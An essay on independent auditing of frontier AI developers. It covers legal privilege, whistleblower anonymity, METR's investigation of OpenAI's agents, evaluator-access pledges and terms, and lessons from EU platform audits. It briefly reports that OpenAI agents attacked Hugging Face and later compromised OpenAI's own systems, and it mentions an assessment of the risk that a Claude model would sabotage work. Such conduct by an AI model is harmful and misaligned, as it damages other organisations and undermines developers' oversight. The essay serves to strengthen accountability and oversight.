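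### Files the auditor may not be allowed to read

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of the evidence an auditor needs. If they agree with the auditor beforehand on how to handle such evidence, a refusal won't look like a cover-up.

**Legal privilege.** In the United States, attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell company lawyers during an internal investigation, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). The privilege does not protect the underlying facts. If the company gives a privileged memo to an outside auditor, it will probably lose the privilege, and an employee who sues for retaliation could then demand the memo. Documents that lawyers prepare for litigation have a separate protection that is harder to lose. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a company kept this protection when it showed such documents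 to its independent auditor.

The company can avoid much of the problem by keeping two files for each case. The compliance team's file holds the original report, the test logs, the decisions and the messages to the reporter, and the auditor reads all of it. The lawyers' file holds their advice. For older cases, where everything went through the lawyers, the auditor can ask for a list with the date, subject, handler and outcome of each, and interview the witnesses about the facts. She should also count the cases the lawyers ran each year. If they took over only the safety cases, the company should have to explain why.

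**Reporters' anonymity.** The EU's Whistleblower Directive forbids a company to reveal a reporter's identity, or details that would give it away, to anyone beyond the staff authorised to handle reports, unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires it. An outside auditor is not automatically one of those staff. Even where no such rule applies, letting an auditor read reports increases the risk that a reporter will be identified.

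In a workable arrangement, the handler replaces names with codes and removes identifying details such as a job title or a date of leave. The hotline's vendor keeps the key to the codes. The auditor reads the edited files on site and makes no copies. Since the handler could also remove something embarrassing, the auditor has the vendor ask each reporter for permission to see the original. She then compares the two versions for everyone who agrees. If most refuse, she reports that she couldn't check the editing, and she doesn't try to identify them.

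Trade secrets matter less in a governance audit than in a test of models. An auditor can check who approved a release, and when, without learning how the model works. If she needs technical details for a disputed whistleblowing case, she can read them on the company's premises and devices. Companies are right to worry about leaks. METR has disclosed that attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

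The harder question is what an auditor can publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, Anthropic showed METR the unredacted text. METR (2026) then publicly assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were convincing. Readers still can't see the redacted text, but they know that an outsider has read it and whether that outsider thought the company had hidden anything important. For an earlier pilot report, METR (2025) also received written answers and interviewed key employees, and it tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence.

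### Six days inside OpenAI

Outsiders' most prominent test of such terms came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the conditions they worked under.

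OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice, for six days on site in all. On the last visit, after pointing out that their data was incomplete, the researchers worked with a fuller set of transcripts. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI limited the team to the week of the attack. That is slightly too narrow, although the team did spend most of its effort on 7 to 13 July. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI investigated and planned to fix the problem, which is where a governance auditor would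 have begun.

The parties agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms in general and that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. According to the front page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

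METR admits in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time, and that this influenced its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows that METR felt this pressure even without a fee.

### The September pledges and the fight over publication

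In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence" days later, and Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access".

Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of these people said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and did not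 seek approval over whole reports. A contract Reuters saw could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which could give either company considerable control over reports without a formal veto.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier has similar publication rights and much deeper access, and METR was the only member that Anthropic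 named.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Their terms differ from METR's at Anthropic, and from each other's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected safety tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
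| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models used only inside the company |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment and will list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. This gives directors a source of information that managers can't edit. But outsiders will learn nothing from Transluce about the models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones they know least about.

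The rules on talking to staff matter most for a governance audit. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to tell them about a suppressed test result would therefore have to identify herself to OpenAI first. She would also have in mind the October dismissals, in which two of the three researchers linked their firing to their contact with outside evaluators.

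Apollo also can't publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let Apollo disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule is sensible because a rumour from one employee is poor evidence, but it also lets OpenAI learn which claim the assessors are pursuing, and OpenAI may be able to work out who made it.

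Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for dictating different terms to each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

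Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to a governance audit, because METR can publish findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. But the arrangement excludes privileged material, which could keep METR out of any whistleblowing case that Anthropic's lawyers handled.

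By early December, the companies had kept part of their pledges. METR had deep access to one developer, and OpenAI had signed its first agreements. Transluce's six-week period can't end before January, and Apollo's four-month period runs into 2027. So OpenAI can name its evaluators by the White House accord's end-of-year deadline, but it will have few findings from them to show its board.

### What audits of online platforms have shown

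The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers, among other things, the company's compliance function, which must be independent of operations. The head of compliance reports directly to the management body and cannot be removed without its approval. An AI developer's head of safety could benefit from the same protection.

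Most platforms hired large accounting firms for the first round of audits, and the reports began to appear in late 2024. X chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's foundation chose Holistic AI, which specialises in auditing algorithms. The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal duty, then gives an overall opinion on the platform. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

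Negative opinions were common in the first round, which shows that auditors will sometimes publicly criticise the company that pays them, at least when the law prescribes the form of the report. But the overall opinion is not very informative, because a platform with one gap in its advertising records receives the same negative opinion as one that ignored most of its duties. Readers have to read the separate conclusions to distinguish the two.

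The reports also disappointed many researchers and campaigners. The law does not say how to measure terms such as "reasonable" and "effective", and auditors often tested platforms against benchmarks that the platforms had set themselves. Auditors were more confident about whether a platform had published a document on time than about whether its measures reduced harm to users. Audit firms also used different methods, which made platforms hard to compare. Some auditors declined to give a conclusion on matters that the European Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about some of the most disputed practices.

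Before the EU's Digital Services Act passed, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that a handful of very large platforms would buy nearly all the audits, so the auditors would depend on a few powerful clients. The Act partly addresses this by barring auditors who have recently sold the platform other services on the same subjects, and by limiting how long one firm can keep a client. There are fewer frontier developers than very large platforms, so their auditors would depend on each client even more.

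Auditors working under the Illinois law could avoid some of these faults by publishing the benchmark for each commitment before the audit starts. They could also report how many commitments the company broke and how serious each breach was, instead of summing up the whole company in one word.

### What a useful report would contain

Readers of an audit report can't see the evidence, so they need to know who did the work and on what terms. Suppose an auditor examined a developer that made six major releases and received eight whistleblowing reports about AI safety in a year. How much outsiders could learn would depend on how she worded her report.

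| Part of the report | Wording of little use | Wording a reader could use |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | "We are independent of the company." | "The company chose us from three bidders and paid a fixed fee. We have sold it nothing else in two years." |
| Scope | "We reviewed safety governance." | "We tested release approvals and safety reports against the framework dated 1 March. We did not test internal use of models." |
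| Access | "The company cooperated fully." | "We asked for all eight safety case files and read six. Lawyers withheld two, both about the same release." |
| Finding | "Controls were generally effective." | "The safety officer approved five of six major releases before launch and the sixth two days after it." |
| Changes to the draft | Nothing | "The company requested eleven changes. We accepted seven corrections of fact and refused four." |
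| Expiry | "Correct at 31 December." | "This conclusion lapses if the company changes its framework or who approves releases." |

The line on expiry follows a proposal by Brundage and colleagues that findings should state their assumptions and expire when one of them fails. They also want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Publishing the number of changes a company requested would help readers check that it stayed within that limit. Auditors could use AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on operating conditions, as a starting point for the terms of their work. Transluce plans to use it in its own report.

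The auditor should give separate conclusions on each control's design, operation and outcome, state the assurance level, and name the commitments that were too vague to test.

Some findings can't go into the public version, because with only eight safety reports even a short remark could identify a reporter. The auditor can publish the total number of reports and keep the details for the complete version. That version should go to directors who don't manage the company and, where the law provides for it, to a regulator. In the public version, the auditor should state that a complete version exists, who received it, and whether the auditor thinks the removed passages would change readers' views.

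The contract should set the report's publication date, because delaying a report until after a launch can be almost as effective as censoring it. The company should publish its reply next to the findings. The Digital Services Act gives a platform one month after a critical audit to explain how it will implement the auditor's recommendations, or to justify its refusal and describe what it will do instead. A developer could voluntarily accept the same deadline, and the next year's auditor could begin by checking whether the developer did what it said it would do in its reply.
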